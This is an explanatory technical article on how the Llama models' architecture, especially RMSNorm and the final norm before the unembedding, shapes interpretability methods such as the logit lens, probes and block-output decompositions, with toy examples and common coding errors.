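# How the architecture of Llama models affects reading the residual stream

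## How a Llama model computes and how its hidden states are read

Llama is a family of language models that Meta has released since February 2023. A Llama model takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words, pieces of words or single characters) and computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Meta publishes the weights, the learned numbers that determine this computation, so anyone with suitable hardware can run a model and record every intermediate value. Sun, Canziani and colleagues describe Llama in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) as one of the most widely used open-weight families, with a strong influence on later ones such as Qwen and Mistral.

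Most attempts to interpret those intermediate values concentrate on the residual stream. Each token position carries one vector of a few thousand numbers (4096 in the smaller models), and every computing block of the network adds its output to that vector. The vector's value after a given layer is a hidden state, written h. Researchers have two main ways to interpret a hidden state. They can pass it through the model's own output step and see which tokens score highest, or they can train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict some property of the text from it. Both methods depend on how the model normalizes its vectors, on its output matrix and on which blocks write to the stream, and Meta changed some of these between releases.

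The models covered here are the dense text models from Llama 1 to Llama 3.3, in which every token passes through the same weights in each layer. Meta's Llama Team chose this design over a mixture of experts, in which each token uses only a few of many parallel MLPs, because they expected more stable training (*The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, 2024). Llama 4 adopted a mixture of experts and left rotary position encoding out of some layers, so results from the older models need to be checked again on Llama 4.

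### One token through the network

When Llama 2 7B, a 2023 model with about seven billion weights, processes the prompt "The capital of Germany is", the tokenizer, a fixed program that cuts text into tokens, turns the last word, "is", into a number between 0 and 31,999. The embedding matrix W_E has one row for each token number, and the row for "is" becomes the first hidden state, h_0, a vector with 4096 entries. This vector is the same wherever "is" appears in the text. OpenAI's GPT-2, the model used in much of the early work on hidden states, adds a position vector at this stage. Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (2023), in *LLaMA*, removed that step and moved the position information into the attention computation of every layer.

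Each of the 32 layers then performs two additions:

a = h + Attention(RMSNorm(h))

h′ = a + MLP(RMSNorm(a))

The vector h is the layer's input, a is the state halfway through the layer, and h′ is the output passed to the next layer. RMSNorm divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries, then multiplies each coordinate by a learned factor, the gain γ. Each block takes this normalized copy as input and adds its output to the original, unnormalized vector. This is called pre-normalization. The original transformer instead normalized on the output side of each block, and Touvron and colleagues say they made the change to improve training stability.

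Only attention moves information between positions. The attention block computes a query vector for "is", compares it with the key vectors of "is" and all earlier tokens, and uses the results to take a weighted average of their value vectors. Units called heads do this in parallel, and Llama 2 7B has 32 of them per layer. Rotary position encoding rotates the queries and keys by angles that depend on their positions, which makes the comparison sensitive to distance. In many Llama models, several query heads share one set of key and value projections, called a key-value head. Meta uses this design, known as grouped-query attention, to speed up text generation and save memory.

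The MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on each position separately. Llama's version, SwiGLU, uses two matrices to expand the 4096 numbers into two vectors of 11,008 numbers each. It applies a smooth nonlinear function to one vector, multiplies the two vectors entry by entry, and uses a third matrix to get back to 4096 numbers.

After the last layer the model applies one more RMSNorm, the final norm, and then the unembedding matrix W_U, which has one row per vocabulary token:

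logits = W_U · FinalNorm(h_32)

The logits are 32,000 raw scores, which the softmax function turns into probabilities that add up to one. These probabilities are for the next token, so the vector that started as the embedding of "is" ends as a prediction of the word after "is". Touvron and colleagues' short account of the architecture mentions only the norms in front of the blocks, but implementations also include a final norm. PyTorch's *llama2* documentation, for instance, lists the parts in order as token embeddings, layers, an RMSNorm on the output and a projection into token space.

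Since every step between h_0 and h_32 is an addition, one can write the last hidden state as a plain sum: the embedding of "is" plus 64 block outputs, two from each layer. Sun and colleagues unroll the equations in just this way. The result is exact for every dense Llama model and needs no measurement. It also explains why anyone would try to read a hidden state from the middle of the network, because the state after layer 14 is a partial sum of the same vector that W_U eventually receives. (The later blocks may of course add something that cancels part of it.)

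Like Llama, GPT-2 builds its hidden states as a running sum and applies norms before its blocks, but other parts differ. *Pre-Training LLMs on a budget* (2025) lists these: GPT-2 has LayerNorm where Llama has RMSNorm, bias vectors where Llama has none, and an MLP with two matrices and GELU where Llama's has three matrices and SwiGLU. A GPT-2 finding that depends only on the running sum should therefore hold for Llama too, but one that involves the norm, the biases or the inside of an MLP needs to be tested on Llama.

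### Where a state can be read

A researcher can read the residual stream at three points in a layer: before attention (h), between attention and the MLP (a), and at the end of the layer (h′). The vector h is the same as the previous layer's output. A researcher can also record what a single block adds to the stream, which is Attention(RMSNorm(h)) or MLP(RMSNorm(a)). A state contains everything that has accumulated in the stream up to that point, whereas a block output is one contribution, which later layers may amplify, leave unused or cancel.

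RMSNorm gives practically the same result for a vector and for the same vector at a hundredth of the length. If a block's output is sent through the final norm on its own, the resulting token scores therefore show which tokens it favours, but not whether it is large enough to matter in the sum. This follows from the definition of RMSNorm, so it holds for any model that uses it.

Papers number Llama's layers differently, so two papers that seem to disagree about where something happens may only be counting differently. Software usually counts from zero. The printout of Llama 2 7B in *Memorization in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2025), for example, numbers the 32 layers from 0 to 31, so "layer 14" is the fifteenth. Sun and colleagues count attention and MLP as separate blocks and start at one, which gives 64 blocks for the same model. Their block 4 is the MLP of layer 1 in the zero-based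 count.

### The models side by side

| Model | Layers | Width | Query heads | Key-value heads | Vocabulary size | Rotary base | W_E and W_U |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 7B | 32 | 4,096 | 32 | 32 | 32,000 | 10,000 (library default) | untied (from parameter count) |
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | 4,096 | 32 | 32 | 32,000 | 10,000 | untied |
| Llama 2 70B | 80 | 8,192 | 64 | 8 | 32,000 | 10,000 | untied |
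| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 4,096 | 32 | 8 | 128,256 | 500,000 | untied |
| Llama 3 70B | 80 | 8,192 | 64 | 8 | 128,256 | 500,000 | untied |
| Llama 3 405B | 126 | 16,384 | 128 | 8 | 128,256 | 500,000 | untied (from parameter count) |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16 | 2,048 | 32 | 8 | 128,256 | 500,000 | tied |

Width is the number of entries in a hidden state. The rotary base is a constant that sets how fast the rotary angles change with position; a larger base suits longer texts. W_E and W_U are "tied" if they share one set of weights and "untied" if they have separately learned weights.

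A few cells in the table rest on weaker evidence. Touvron and colleagues do not state a rotary base for Llama 1, so the table gives 10,000, the default in a software library (Keras' *LlamaBackbone model*). They also do not say whether the embedding and unembedding matrices are separate, but the parameter count shows that they are. The 7B model would have 6.74 billion parameters with two matrices of 32,000 by 4,096 and 6.61 billion with one, and the paper reports 6.7 billion. The 405B model would have 405.9 billion with two and 403.8 billion with one, which also fits two matrices, though less clearly. Meta's *LLaMA 3.2 1B* model card lists shared embeddings for both the 1B and 3B models.

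The Llama Team give the vocabulary of Llama 3 as 128,000 tokens. The released matrices have 128,256 rows because special tokens, such as the marker for the beginning of a text, are numbered from 128,000 upwards. *Llama 2* (2023) reports that only the 34B and 70B Llama 2 models use grouped-query attention. Consistent with this, the module printout of the 7B model shows that its key and value projections each output the full 4,096 numbers, enough for 32 heads of 128 numbers each.

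Llama 2 70B and Llama 3 70B have the same depth, width, heads and MLP size (28,672), and differ only in vocabulary and rotary base among the settings in the table. Comparing them is still not a controlled experiment, because Meta trained Llama 2 on 2 trillion tokens and Llama 3 on about 15 trillion. Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B also differ in vocabulary and rotary base, but the newer model shares its key-value heads and has a larger MLP as well, 14,336 wide instead of 11,008.

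### Vocabulary projection

The forward pass applies the output step once, after the last layer. A vocabulary projection, better known as the logit lens, applies it earlier:

token scores at layer l = W_U · FinalNorm(h_l)

At the last layer, this formula reproduces the model's logits, which makes it useful for testing the code. At any other layer, it gives the logits the model would output if the remaining layers added nothing. The term also covers multiplying W_U with a vector from the weights, such as a column of an MLP matrix, to see which tokens that vector promotes.

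The method comes from *interpreting GPT* (2020), a blog post by the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, which mainly used the version of GPT-2 with 1.5 billion weights, 48 layers and a width of 1,600. That model uses the same matrix to embed input tokens and to compute output scores. Nostalgebraist could therefore treat the matrix as a dictionary between vectors and the 50,257 tokens of the vocabulary, valid for the first and last vectors, and test whether it also worked for those in between. It mostly did. The earliest layers gave nonsense or shallow guesses that were the right kind of word but little more. The guesses then improved until they matched the final output, often well before the last layer. After "We train GPT-3, an aut", for example, the middle layers favoured the continuation "oreceptor", and only later layers gave "oregressive".

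The post's plots differ from the formula above in that they show the states after normalization but before the learned rescaling, which in Llama is the gain.

Training only requires W_U to decode the last hidden state, so projecting earlier states through it might not work. As nostalgebraist points out, a network could compute exactly what GPT-2 computes while each layer first rotates its vector in some arbitrary way. The vectors would keep all their information, but projecting one from a middle layer would produce nonsense. Two things make such rotations less likely. Each layer adds to its input, which preserves the coordinates by default, and training with weight decay, which penalizes large weights, favours many small changes over a few big ones. Both apply to Llama as well, since it uses the same residual sum and Touvron and colleagues trained Llama 1 with a weight decay of 0.1. These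 reasons make shared coordinates plausible but don't guarantee them, so how well they hold in a given layer has to be measured.

The post's evidence that GPT-2 discards its input at once is weaker than it first looked. nostalgebraist drew that conclusion from a plot in which the distribution jumped away from the input token after the first layer. Readers objected that the plot used the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is not a distance, so a jump in it can mislead. The jump was much smaller when measured against the input instead of the output, and the input token often kept a rank in the hundreds or low thousands among some 50,000. A later notebook applied the method to other models, including GPT-Neo and CTRL, and added a modified decoder that nostalgebraist said helped dramatically with some of them. So even before Llama existed, the plain projection worked better on some models than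 on others.

### Probes and the tuned lens

A probe drops the assumption that W_U can read the state. The researcher collects hidden states from texts with known labels, say true and false statements, and fits a vector w and a constant b so that

p = σ(w · h + b)

comes close to the labels, where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. This is the simplest, linear form, and the property can be anything for which labels exist.

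A vocabulary projection and a probe differ mainly in where their directions come from. For Llama 2 7B, a vocabulary projection compares the normalized state with 32,000 fixed directions, the rows of W_U, which the model learned in order to predict tokens. It needs no labels, and its results are always tokens. A probe learns a direction that may be unrelated to any row of W_U, so it can detect information that doesn't appear in the token scores. However, it relies on a different assumption, that the labels isolate the property in question. If the true statements in the training set are also shorter than the false ones, for example, the probe may have learned to detect length instead of truth.

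The tuned lens, which Belrose and colleagues introduced in 2023, is a vocabulary projection with a trained affine map for each layer. The map, a matrix multiplication plus a constant vector, is applied before the final norm.

Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues count both lenses among the tools for finding out what a representation encodes. They list the layer at which a representation is "ready" as a separate question. An early reading of Llama 2 is relevant to both questions.

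### Reading "The capital of Germany is"

In *Decoding intermediate activations in llama-2-7b*, Nina Rimsky (2023) ran the German prompt through Llama 2 7B and recorded each layer's attention and MLP outputs at the final token, "is", both before and after they were added to the residual stream. Rimsky decoded each vector by passing it through the final norm and the unembedding matrix. Earlier work with the tuned lens had decoded only the output of whole layers.

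The first layer acted much like a table of common word pairs, with "nt", as in "isn't", as its top token. Words related to the answer first appeared at layer 11 (the layers are numbered 0 to 31), with "Metropol" and the Slavic "grad", which she translates as "city". Relevant context in English followed at layer 14. At layer 19 she saw "capital" and "Germany" combine into "Berlin", and over layers 20 to 24 the probability of "Berlin" rose from under 1% to 96%. It then fell somewhat toward the end as "the", "one", "located" and other possible continuations of "The capital of Germany is" became more likely.

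These measurements come from a Llama model, but from only one prompt. They show the layer at which a word starts to rank high, which may be later than the layer at which the related information enters the state. "City" ranks high from layer 11 on because the state then points far enough along certain rows of W_U. The country or the topic may well have been in the vector earlier, in directions to which W_U gives little weight, and a probe might have found it there.

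Rimsky also took attention activations from the words "Croissant, Cheese, Baguette", scaled them by 0.7 and mixed them into the attention output for the German prompt. When she did this at layer 13, the model continued with "the most popular city in the world". At layer 14, where the projection had first shown the relevant context in English, the model wrote that the capital of Germany is the city of Paris, and "France" appeared among the decoded tokens at layer 19. The intervention took effect at the layer the projection had singled out, which is better evidence than a list of tokens alone. However, the comparison uses only one prompt, and she picked the scaling factor by trial.

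She found that the attention output of layer 24 favoured tokens related to countries, whatever the prompt. For "Pineapples are a delicious fruit", it pointed to Hawaii, although the model went on to write about eating them fresh or using them in cooking. The final prediction alone doesn't show this contribution, which is a good reason to examine block outputs separately.

A reader commented under the post that feeding vectors into the attention module by hand gave numbers that did not match the post's. The reader had left out the RMSNorm before the attention block, and the numbers agreed once it was restored.

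## Why the final norm comes before the unembedding

The reader who could not reproduce Rimsky's numbers had left out only the norm before an attention block. Leaving out the final norm causes a similar error in a vocabulary projection. This follows from the equations, so it holds for every dense Llama model, although the size of the error depends on the weights.

### The formula and its two effects

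For a hidden state h, the final norm computes for each coordinate i

FinalNorm(h)_i = γ_i · h_i / r(h), with r(h) = √(mean(h²) + ε)

Here mean(h²) is the average of the squared entries of h. The constant ε, often one millionth, prevents division by zero and rarely matters otherwise. The divisor r(h) is the same for every coordinate, but each coordinate has its own gain γ_i.

Dividing by r(h) scales all logits at a position by the same factor, so their ranking stays the same but the gaps between them change. The division therefore acts as a temperature, the number by which users divide logits to make generated text more or less random. It flattens the softmax distribution if r(h) is above one and sharpens it if r(h) is below one. It also brings all states to the same length. In Llama 2 7B, whose states have 4,096 coordinates, that length is 64 (the square root of 4,096), whichever layer the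 state came from.

Someone who only wants the ten highest-ranked tokens at one layer and position could therefore skip the division. Comparing probabilities across layers or positions requires it, because r(h) differs from state to state.

The gain has a different value for each coordinate, so it can change the ranking of tokens. A toy model with two coordinates and two tokens shows this. Token A's row of W_U is (1, 0) and token B's is (0, 1), so the logits are the two entries of the vector that W_U multiplies. Let h = (6, 8) and γ = (2, 0.5).

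- With no norm, the logits are 6 and 8, and the softmax gives B a probability of 0.88.
- With the division only, r(h) = √((36 + 64)/2) ≈ 7.07, the logits are 0.85 and 1.13, and B still wins, at 0.57.
- With the gain as well, the logits are 1.70 and 0.57, and A wins at 0.76.

The last result is the model's actual prediction. Nostalgebraist's GPT-2 plots, which show states before the learned rescaling, correspond to the second case. In a real Llama model, the damage from omitting the gain γ depends on how much γ varies between coordinates. If all its entries were equal, omitting it would change only the sharpness of the predicted distribution.

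The case for applying both operations rests on training. During training W_U only ever multiplied vectors that had already passed through the division and the gain. Under plain gradient descent, each update to the matrix is

ΔW_U = η · (y − p) · xᵀ

where x is the normalized last state, p is the vector of predicted probabilities, y has a one at the correct token and zeros elsewhere, and η is the step size. Each update thus adds a multiple of x to every row. Apart from its random starting values, a row of W_U would then be a weighted sum of normalized states. (Practical optimizers rescale the updates entry by entry, and a tied matrix receives further updates from its use as W_E, so this is only the simplest case.) Nothing in this process prepares W_U for an unnormalized vector.

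### Folding the gain into W_U

Multiplying coordinate i by γ_i and then applying W_U gives the same result as multiplying column i of W_U by γ_i beforehand. The gain can therefore move into the matrix:

W̃ = W_U · diag(γ), so that logits = W̃ · h / r(h)

In the toy model, W̃ has rows (2, 0) and (0, 0.5). Multiplying it by (6, 8) gives (12, 4), and dividing by 7.07 gives 1.70 and 0.57, as before. The folded matrix is exact and is the right one for comparing a direction in the residual stream with a token. A tied model such as Llama 3.2 1B needs a separate copy of the matrix for this, because folding the gain into the shared weights would also change the input embeddings.

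Folding also shows why W_U is hard to interpret without γ. In an untied model, doubling γ_i and halving column i of W_U leaves the outputs unchanged for every text, because the predictions depend only on the product of the two. How training splits that product between the gain and the matrix depends on factors such as the starting values and the optimizer, so a projection that uses W_U alone depends on them too.

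The division by r(h) can't be folded into the unembedding matrix, because r(h) depends on h. If a fixed matrix M could do both the normalization and the unembedding, doubling h would double the output M · h. But doubling h also doubles r(h), so the normalized state and the output stay the same (ignoring ε). The output can both double and stay the same only if M · h is zero for every h.

This one remaining nonlinearity makes it harder to split a prediction into parts. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Khara and colleagues fine-tuned every GPT-2 model to work without normalization layers, and GPT-2 XL's validation loss rose by only about 0.03. The logits of such a model are linear in the last hidden state. But the method required changing the weights, and they tested it on GPT-2, whose LayerNorm subtracts the mean, unlike Llama's RMSNorm. A researcher who studies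 a Llama model as Meta released it still has to account for the division in the final norm.

### Reading the output of a single block

The last hidden state is the token's embedding plus the outputs of all attention and MLP blocks. If b_k stands for one of these parts, the folded formula splits into a sum:

logits = Σ_k W̃ · b_k / r(h_last)

Every part is divided by the same number, r(h_last), which is computed from the complete last state. Each term is that part's contribution to the logits, and the terms add up exactly to the model's logits. This decomposition needs the complete forward pass because r(h_last) isn't known until the last layer has run.

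The other option is to send each block's output through the final norm by itself, which divides it by its own r(b_k). The token ranking for that block stays the same, because only the divisor differs, but the results no longer add up. In the toy model, suppose that three parts make up the state (6, 8):

| Part | Contribution to A and B (shared divisor) | A and B after norming the part alone |
|---|---|---|
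| (6, 0) | 1.697 and 0 | 2.828 and 0 |
| (0, 7.9) | 0 and 0.559 | 0 and 0.707 |
| (0, 0.1) | 0 and 0.007 | 0 and 0.707 |
| Sum | 1.697 and 0.566 | 2.828 and 1.414 |

Only the shared divisor reproduces the model's logits, 1.697 and 0.566. Normalizing each part separately makes (0, 7.9) and (0, 0.1) look identical, and a softmax over either gives B a probability of 0.67, even though the first part contributes 79 times as much to B's logit as the second.

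In her study of Llama 2 7B, Rimsky normed each block's output separately, so her finding that the attention output of layer 24 favours countries is about that output's direction. Measuring how much the output affected the prediction about pineapples would require calculating its contribution with the shared divisor. *LogitLens4LLMs* (Wang, 2025) extended this kind of analysis to Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Its toolkit records the attention output, the state between attention and the MLP, the MLP output and the state at the end of the layer. Wang's projection formula correctly applies the final norm before the unembedding. This gives an ordinary vocabulary projection for the two states, but for the attention and MLP outputs one must also choose a divisor.

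*TriLens* (Yang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) applies the final norm and W_U separately to the attention output, the MLP output and the residual state at every layer, with no further rescaling. Its aim is to detect hallucinations, answers that are fluent but wrong or unsupported. It keeps only the entropy of each resulting distribution, which is low when a few tokens hold most of the probability and high when it is spread over many. For the 32 layers of Llama 3 8B, this gives 96 numbers per answer, and a small neural network learned to separate correct from hallucinated answers from these numbers.

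On the instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B, the detector reached an AUROC between 0.886 and 0.943 on four question-answering benchmarks. AUROC is the probability that a detector ranks a randomly chosen hallucinated answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen correct one, so 0.5 is chance. ICR Probe, the best earlier method in most comparisons, reached 0.740 to 0.791 on the same model. Adding either the attention or the MLP entropies to those of the residual state improved the results for all three models on all four benchmarks. For Llama 3, the MLP entropies helped more. Repeating the residual entropies three times, to match the number of inputs, gave almost no improvement, so the block outputs carry extra information.

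Yang and colleagues describe the entropy of a block output as a readout preference of an isolated write, and they warn against treating it as a prediction of the next token. Norming a block's output alone gives the distribution that would result if the stream contained nothing else, which never happens in the running model. If the output's root mean square is a tenth of the complete state's, norming it alone makes its logits ten times as large as its true contributions, which sharpens the softmax. Low entropy in an MLP output therefore shows that its direction strongly favours a few tokens, but not that the MLP has determined the model's answer. The detector can still use these entropies as long as they differ between correct and hallucinated answers.

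Contributions computed with the shared divisor account for one forward pass but don't predict what would happen without a given block. If we remove (6, 0) from the toy state, r falls from 7.07 to 5.66, and B's logit rises from 0.57 to 0.71, although (6, 0) contributed nothing to B. Some neurons affect predictions largely by changing r. In a real model, removing a block also changes the input to every later block, which no accounting at the last layer can capture.

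The same effect complicates comparisons between layers. Suppose the state is (6, 0) after one layer and the next layer adds (0, 8). That layer writes nothing along A's direction, but it makes the state larger, so the norm scales down what was already there. The projected logit of A falls from 2.83 to 1.70, which looks like suppression of A.

Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) report in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* that when Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B and models from two other families count letters in words, the correct count is often present inside the model, and components in the last layers then suppress it. One of their measures is the correct token's logit minus the average logit of its strongest competitors. They chose it partly because it is linear in the residual stream, but for a state before the final norm this is true only if r(h) stays fixed. Dividing by r(h) can't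 change the sign of the difference, because r(h) is positive. So if the correct count leads in one layer and trails in the next, the later layer must have changed the direction of the state. If the lead only shrinks, the cause may be a larger r(h).

### Errors in the code and how to find them

Comparing the last-layer projection with the logits the model returned catches most mistakes. The two must match for every token in the vocabulary, apart from small rounding errors. Applying the main mistakes to the toy state, where the correct answer is A at 0.76, shows why the comparison has to cover the values as well as the top token.

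| What the code does | Result for h = (6, 8) | How to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Applies no norm | B at 0.88 | Logits have the wrong scale and often the wrong order |
| Divides but omits the gain | B at 0.57 | Order can change; recomputing with γ restores the match |
| Applies the gain but doesn't divide | A at 0.9997 | All logits are too large or too small by one factor |
| Uses the LayerNorm formula | B at 0.92 | Subtracts a mean; compare the output with the model's own norm module |
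| Applies the final norm twice | A at 0.92 | Last-layer logits match when the code skips its norm |
| Uses a layer's input norm | Depends on that layer's gain | Compare the gain vector in the code with that of the final norm |

Plotting the code's logits against the model's own for one position helps to tell these errors apart. If only the division is missing, all points lie on a straight line through the origin with slope r(h). A wrong gain scatters the points. The simplest way to avoid the first four errors is to call the model's own final norm instead of reimplementing it. This also avoids a source of rounding differences, since a common Llama implementation computes r(h) in 32-bit precision even when the model runs in 16-bit.

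#### The LayerNorm formula

LayerNorm, which GPT-2 uses, subtracts the mean of the entries and then divides by their standard deviation. It turns (6, 8) into (−1, 1), which the gain scales to (−2, 0.5), so B gets the higher logit. Applying LayerNorm to a Llama model is an easy mistake to make when adapting GPT-2 code. It is also easy to miss, because LayerNorm and Llama's RMSNorm give nearly the same result when the mean of the entries is small compared with their root mean square.

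In a Hugging Face forum thread, *Outputs.hidden_states[0][-1] always returns the same logit regardless of the question*, a user tried to read every layer of Llama 3.2 Vision 11B, a multimodal relative of the text models. The user's code subtracted the mean, divided by the standard deviation and multiplied by the weights of Llama's norm. For the last layer, this should have reproduced the generated text. Instead, the first token was always the same wrong Chinese character, whatever the question, though the later tokens shown in the post were right (" image", " presents", " a", " close" and so on).

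The later tokens were correct despite the wrong formula, so agreement on the top token is too weak a test of the formula. The wrong first token probably has a different cause. For the first generated token, the library returns states for the whole prompt, and the user's code picks the prediction at position zero. That position usually holds the beginning-of-text token. Later tokens can't influence the state there, which would explain why the output never changed with the question. Comparing the logits at the last prompt position would have distinguished the indexing mistake from the norm mistake.

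#### The wrong layer's norm

The norms inside the layers divide a given vector by the same r(h) as the final norm does (if ε is the same), but each has its own gain. Code that uses the next block's input norm for intermediate states therefore applies the wrong gain. The last-layer test can miss this mistake because no block follows the last layer, so the code will naturally switch to the final norm there and its logits will match perfectly. Checking that the code uses the same norm at every layer will catch it.

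Datta and colleagues project states from before attention and before the MLP, after applying what they call the "corresponding" normalization. This could mean the input norm of the attention or MLP block, or the final norm. If they used the input norms, a change in the score of the correct count between two layers could come partly from a change of gain. Their activation patching avoids this ambiguity because it copies states from one run of the model into another and measures the effect on the actual output.

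#### A state that is already normalized

Hugging Face's Transformers library can return the hidden states along with the logits. For Llama 2 7B, the list has 33 entries, one for the embedding and one for each of the 32 layers. The last entry may be the state after the final norm rather than the raw state after layer 31, in which case code that applies the final norm to every entry normalizes the last one twice.

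Applying the norm twice also applies the gain twice, so each coordinate is multiplied by γ_i² instead of γ_i. The second division can't undo this because it scales every coordinate equally. For h = (6, 8), A is still the top token, but its probability is too high, at 0.92. For other states, the top token changes. When h = (1, 8), the top token should be B, because 0.5 · 8 is larger than 2 · 1, but squaring the gains makes it A, because 4 · 1 is larger than 0.25 · 8.

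Hugging Face's *Model outputs*, for version 5.10.2 of the library, warns that the last entry of `hidden_states` may differ from a separate output called `last_hidden_state`, since some models normalize or otherwise process the last state before returning it. It doesn't name those models, so it leaves open whether the two match in Llama. The Llama implementation produces `last_hidden_state` after the final norm, so if they match, the last entry of `hidden_states` is already normalized. One developer, ciaoyizhen, called the two "functionally equivalent" when proposing to swap one for the other in TRL, a Hugging Face library for training language models, but a remark in a proposed change is weak evidence.

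The library has also changed how it collects the states. Cyrilvallez (2026), in *[core] Faster and thread-safe check_model_inputs implementation*, introduced forward hooks, small functions that run whenever a chosen module produces output, in place of a mechanism that temporarily rewrote the model's functions on each call. With the old mechanism, two threads running the same model at once could corrupt each other's collected states. The developers merged the change in February 2026 and did not carry it over to version 4. Hugging Face's *Tracing model intermediate outputs* explains that the hooks collect the output of each decoder block, and it names Llama's code as an example. A block's output is unnormalized, but the library may still replace the last entry afterwards.

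It is best to test the installed version, which takes a few lines of code. The test computes the last-layer logits from the final list entry twice, once with W_U alone and once with the final norm followed by W_U. The entry is already normalized if the first result matches the model's logits, and raw if the second does. A hook on the last decoder layer gives the raw state in either case.

The error can also mislead people who train probes. If 32 entries are raw and one is normalized, a sudden change in a probe's results at the last entry may be due to the norm rather than layer 31.

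#### A formula without the residual

Wang also gives an equation for how a layer updates the state that leaves out the h the layer carries over. Anyone who rebuilt the states from that equation would lose the running sum, which is another reason to take states from the running model and not from a formula in a paper. The omission should not affect the output of Wang's toolkit, which wraps the model's original modules and keeps their computation.

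### What the norm does not fix

Perfect agreement at the last layer shows that the code is right, but it gives little evidence of how far to trust a projection from layer 10. The final norm rescales coordinates without moving anything from one coordinate to another, so it can't undo the rotations between layers that nostalgebraist described as possible.

In the toy model, suppose the middle layers represent "the answer is A" as (0, 10), and the last layer adds (10, −10), which gives (10, 0) and a final prediction of A. A correctly normalized projection of the middle state gives B a probability of 0.67, although that state already determines the answer.

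In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026) say they used the tuned lens because of this possibility, since its trained map can mix coordinates before the final norm. They gave Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and two models from other families Wikipedia passages cut off at random points, and recorded the top token after each layer. In the early layers, it was mostly one of the ten most frequent tokens in the corpus, which include common words and punctuation. Roughly 60 to 80% of these early top guesses, depending on the model, had changed by the final layer. For Llama 3 8B, when one of these ten tokens was on top after the first layer, the final top token was different about 80% of the time.

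Some of those common tokens may come from the trained map, since it learns to match the final distribution even where the state contains little information about the next word.

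## What pre-normalization with RMSNorm leaves in the residual stream

The norms before each attention and MLP block remove the length of the hidden state, as does the final norm. Each norm works on a copy, so the vector in the residual stream keeps its length. The blocks don't receive this length as input, but it affects how much every later block can change the state.

### Why states get longer

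If b_1 is the output of the first attention block, b_2 that of the first MLP, and so on, the unnormalized running sum after k blocks is

h = h_0 + b_1 + b_2 + … + b_k

The length of a state, ‖h‖, is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. (The divisor r(h) is this length divided by the square root of the width, which is 64 in Llama 2 7B.) Adding a block output b changes it as follows:

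‖h + b‖² = ‖h‖² + ‖b‖² + 2 h · b

The term ‖b‖² is always positive, so the state gets longer unless b points against it enough to make h · b less than −‖b‖²/2. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) calls this a geometric bias toward growth. It adds that block outputs tend to point partly along the state because each block computes its output from that state.

Suppose the embedding and all 64 block outputs of Llama 2 7B had length 1 and independent random directions. The products h · b would average zero, so the state's squared length would grow by about one with each block, and the last state's length would be about √65, or 8.1. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) derives the same square-root growth. It concludes that a late block can overwrite the state only if its output is about as long as the state, so outputs would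 have to grow with depth too.

### Why later outputs turn the state less

The next block receives only the direction of the state, so what matters is the angle by which b turns it. If b is perpendicular to h, then

tan(angle) = ‖b‖ / ‖h‖

In the simple case, the state h starts at length 1 and each block adds a perpendicular output b of length 1. The first output turns the state by 45°, but the last turns it by only 7.1° because the state has grown to length 8 by then. Changing the direction of b could increase this last angle only slightly, since an output shorter than the state can turn it by at most arcsin(‖b‖/‖h‖), which is 7.2° here.

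A block can't adapt its output to the length of a particular state. If we doubled the state h at one position, its normalized copy would stay the same (ignoring ε). The block would then add the same output b, which would change the state's direction about half as much. Training can make a late block's outputs larger, but only to suit the typical length. As *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* points out, the output will then be too small for tokens with unusually long states and too large for those with short ones.

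In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) ran ten school mathematics problems from the GSM8K dataset through Llama 3.1 70B. The states grew quickly with depth, and the block outputs grew more slowly. The length of an output relative to the state was fairly steady in the first half of the network, dropped sharply near the middle, and rose again in the last few layers. The 8B and 405B models showed a similar pattern. In Qwen 3, which also uses pre-normalization, the later layers' contributions declined less. The architecture alone therefore doesn't explain the sharp drop, and neither does the square-root model, which predicts a smooth decline.

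They also measured the cosine similarity between each output and the state, which is positive if the output strengthens what is already there and negative if it erases some of it. It was mostly negative in much of the first half of the layers and turned positive around the middle. The state can still grow while outputs erase part of it, because by the formula above it gets longer whenever the cosine is greater than −‖b‖/(2‖h‖). For example, an output half as long as the state with a cosine of −0.2 makes the state about 2% longer.

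The main consequence for comparing layers is that neighbouring states look almost identical. If a block's output is perpendicular to the state and a tenth as long, the old and new states have a cosine similarity of 0.995. Csordás and colleagues found that the similarity between neighbouring layers is often close to 1, and they recommend looking at the block outputs instead.

The same effect applies to vocabulary projections. In the second half of the network, the top five projected tokens increasingly overlapped with the model's final top five, which Csordás and colleagues interpret as gradual refinement of the prediction. However, some of this overlap is geometric. If the remaining blocks barely change the state's direction, any fixed readout will give similar results before and after them.

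Their layer-skipping experiments are better evidence. Skipping a layer in the second half had little effect on what later layers computed, but it changed the output probabilities about as much as skipping an early layer. A small change in the residual stream's direction can therefore greatly affect the prediction, for instance if it raises the probability of one of two closely ranked tokens over the other.

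### LayerNorm and the all-ones vector

Besides subtracting the mean, GPT-2's LayerNorm adds a learned bias β after applying the gain, which adds W_U · β to the logits. This offset is the same for every text, layer and position, so a projection from GPT-2 favors some tokens regardless of the state. Llama's norm has no such bias, so if common words rank high in a plain vocabulary projection from a Llama model, the preference must come from the state and the folded matrix W̃. The tuned lens can reintroduce a constant offset, because its trained map includes a constant vector.

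LayerNorm also differs from RMSNorm in subtracting the mean from every entry of h. *Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm* (Gupta, Ozdemir and Anumanchipalli, 2024) describes this as removing the component of h along the all-ones vector (1, 1, …, 1). The rest of LayerNorm cannot recover that component. RMSNorm keeps it, so Llama could in principle use it to store information.

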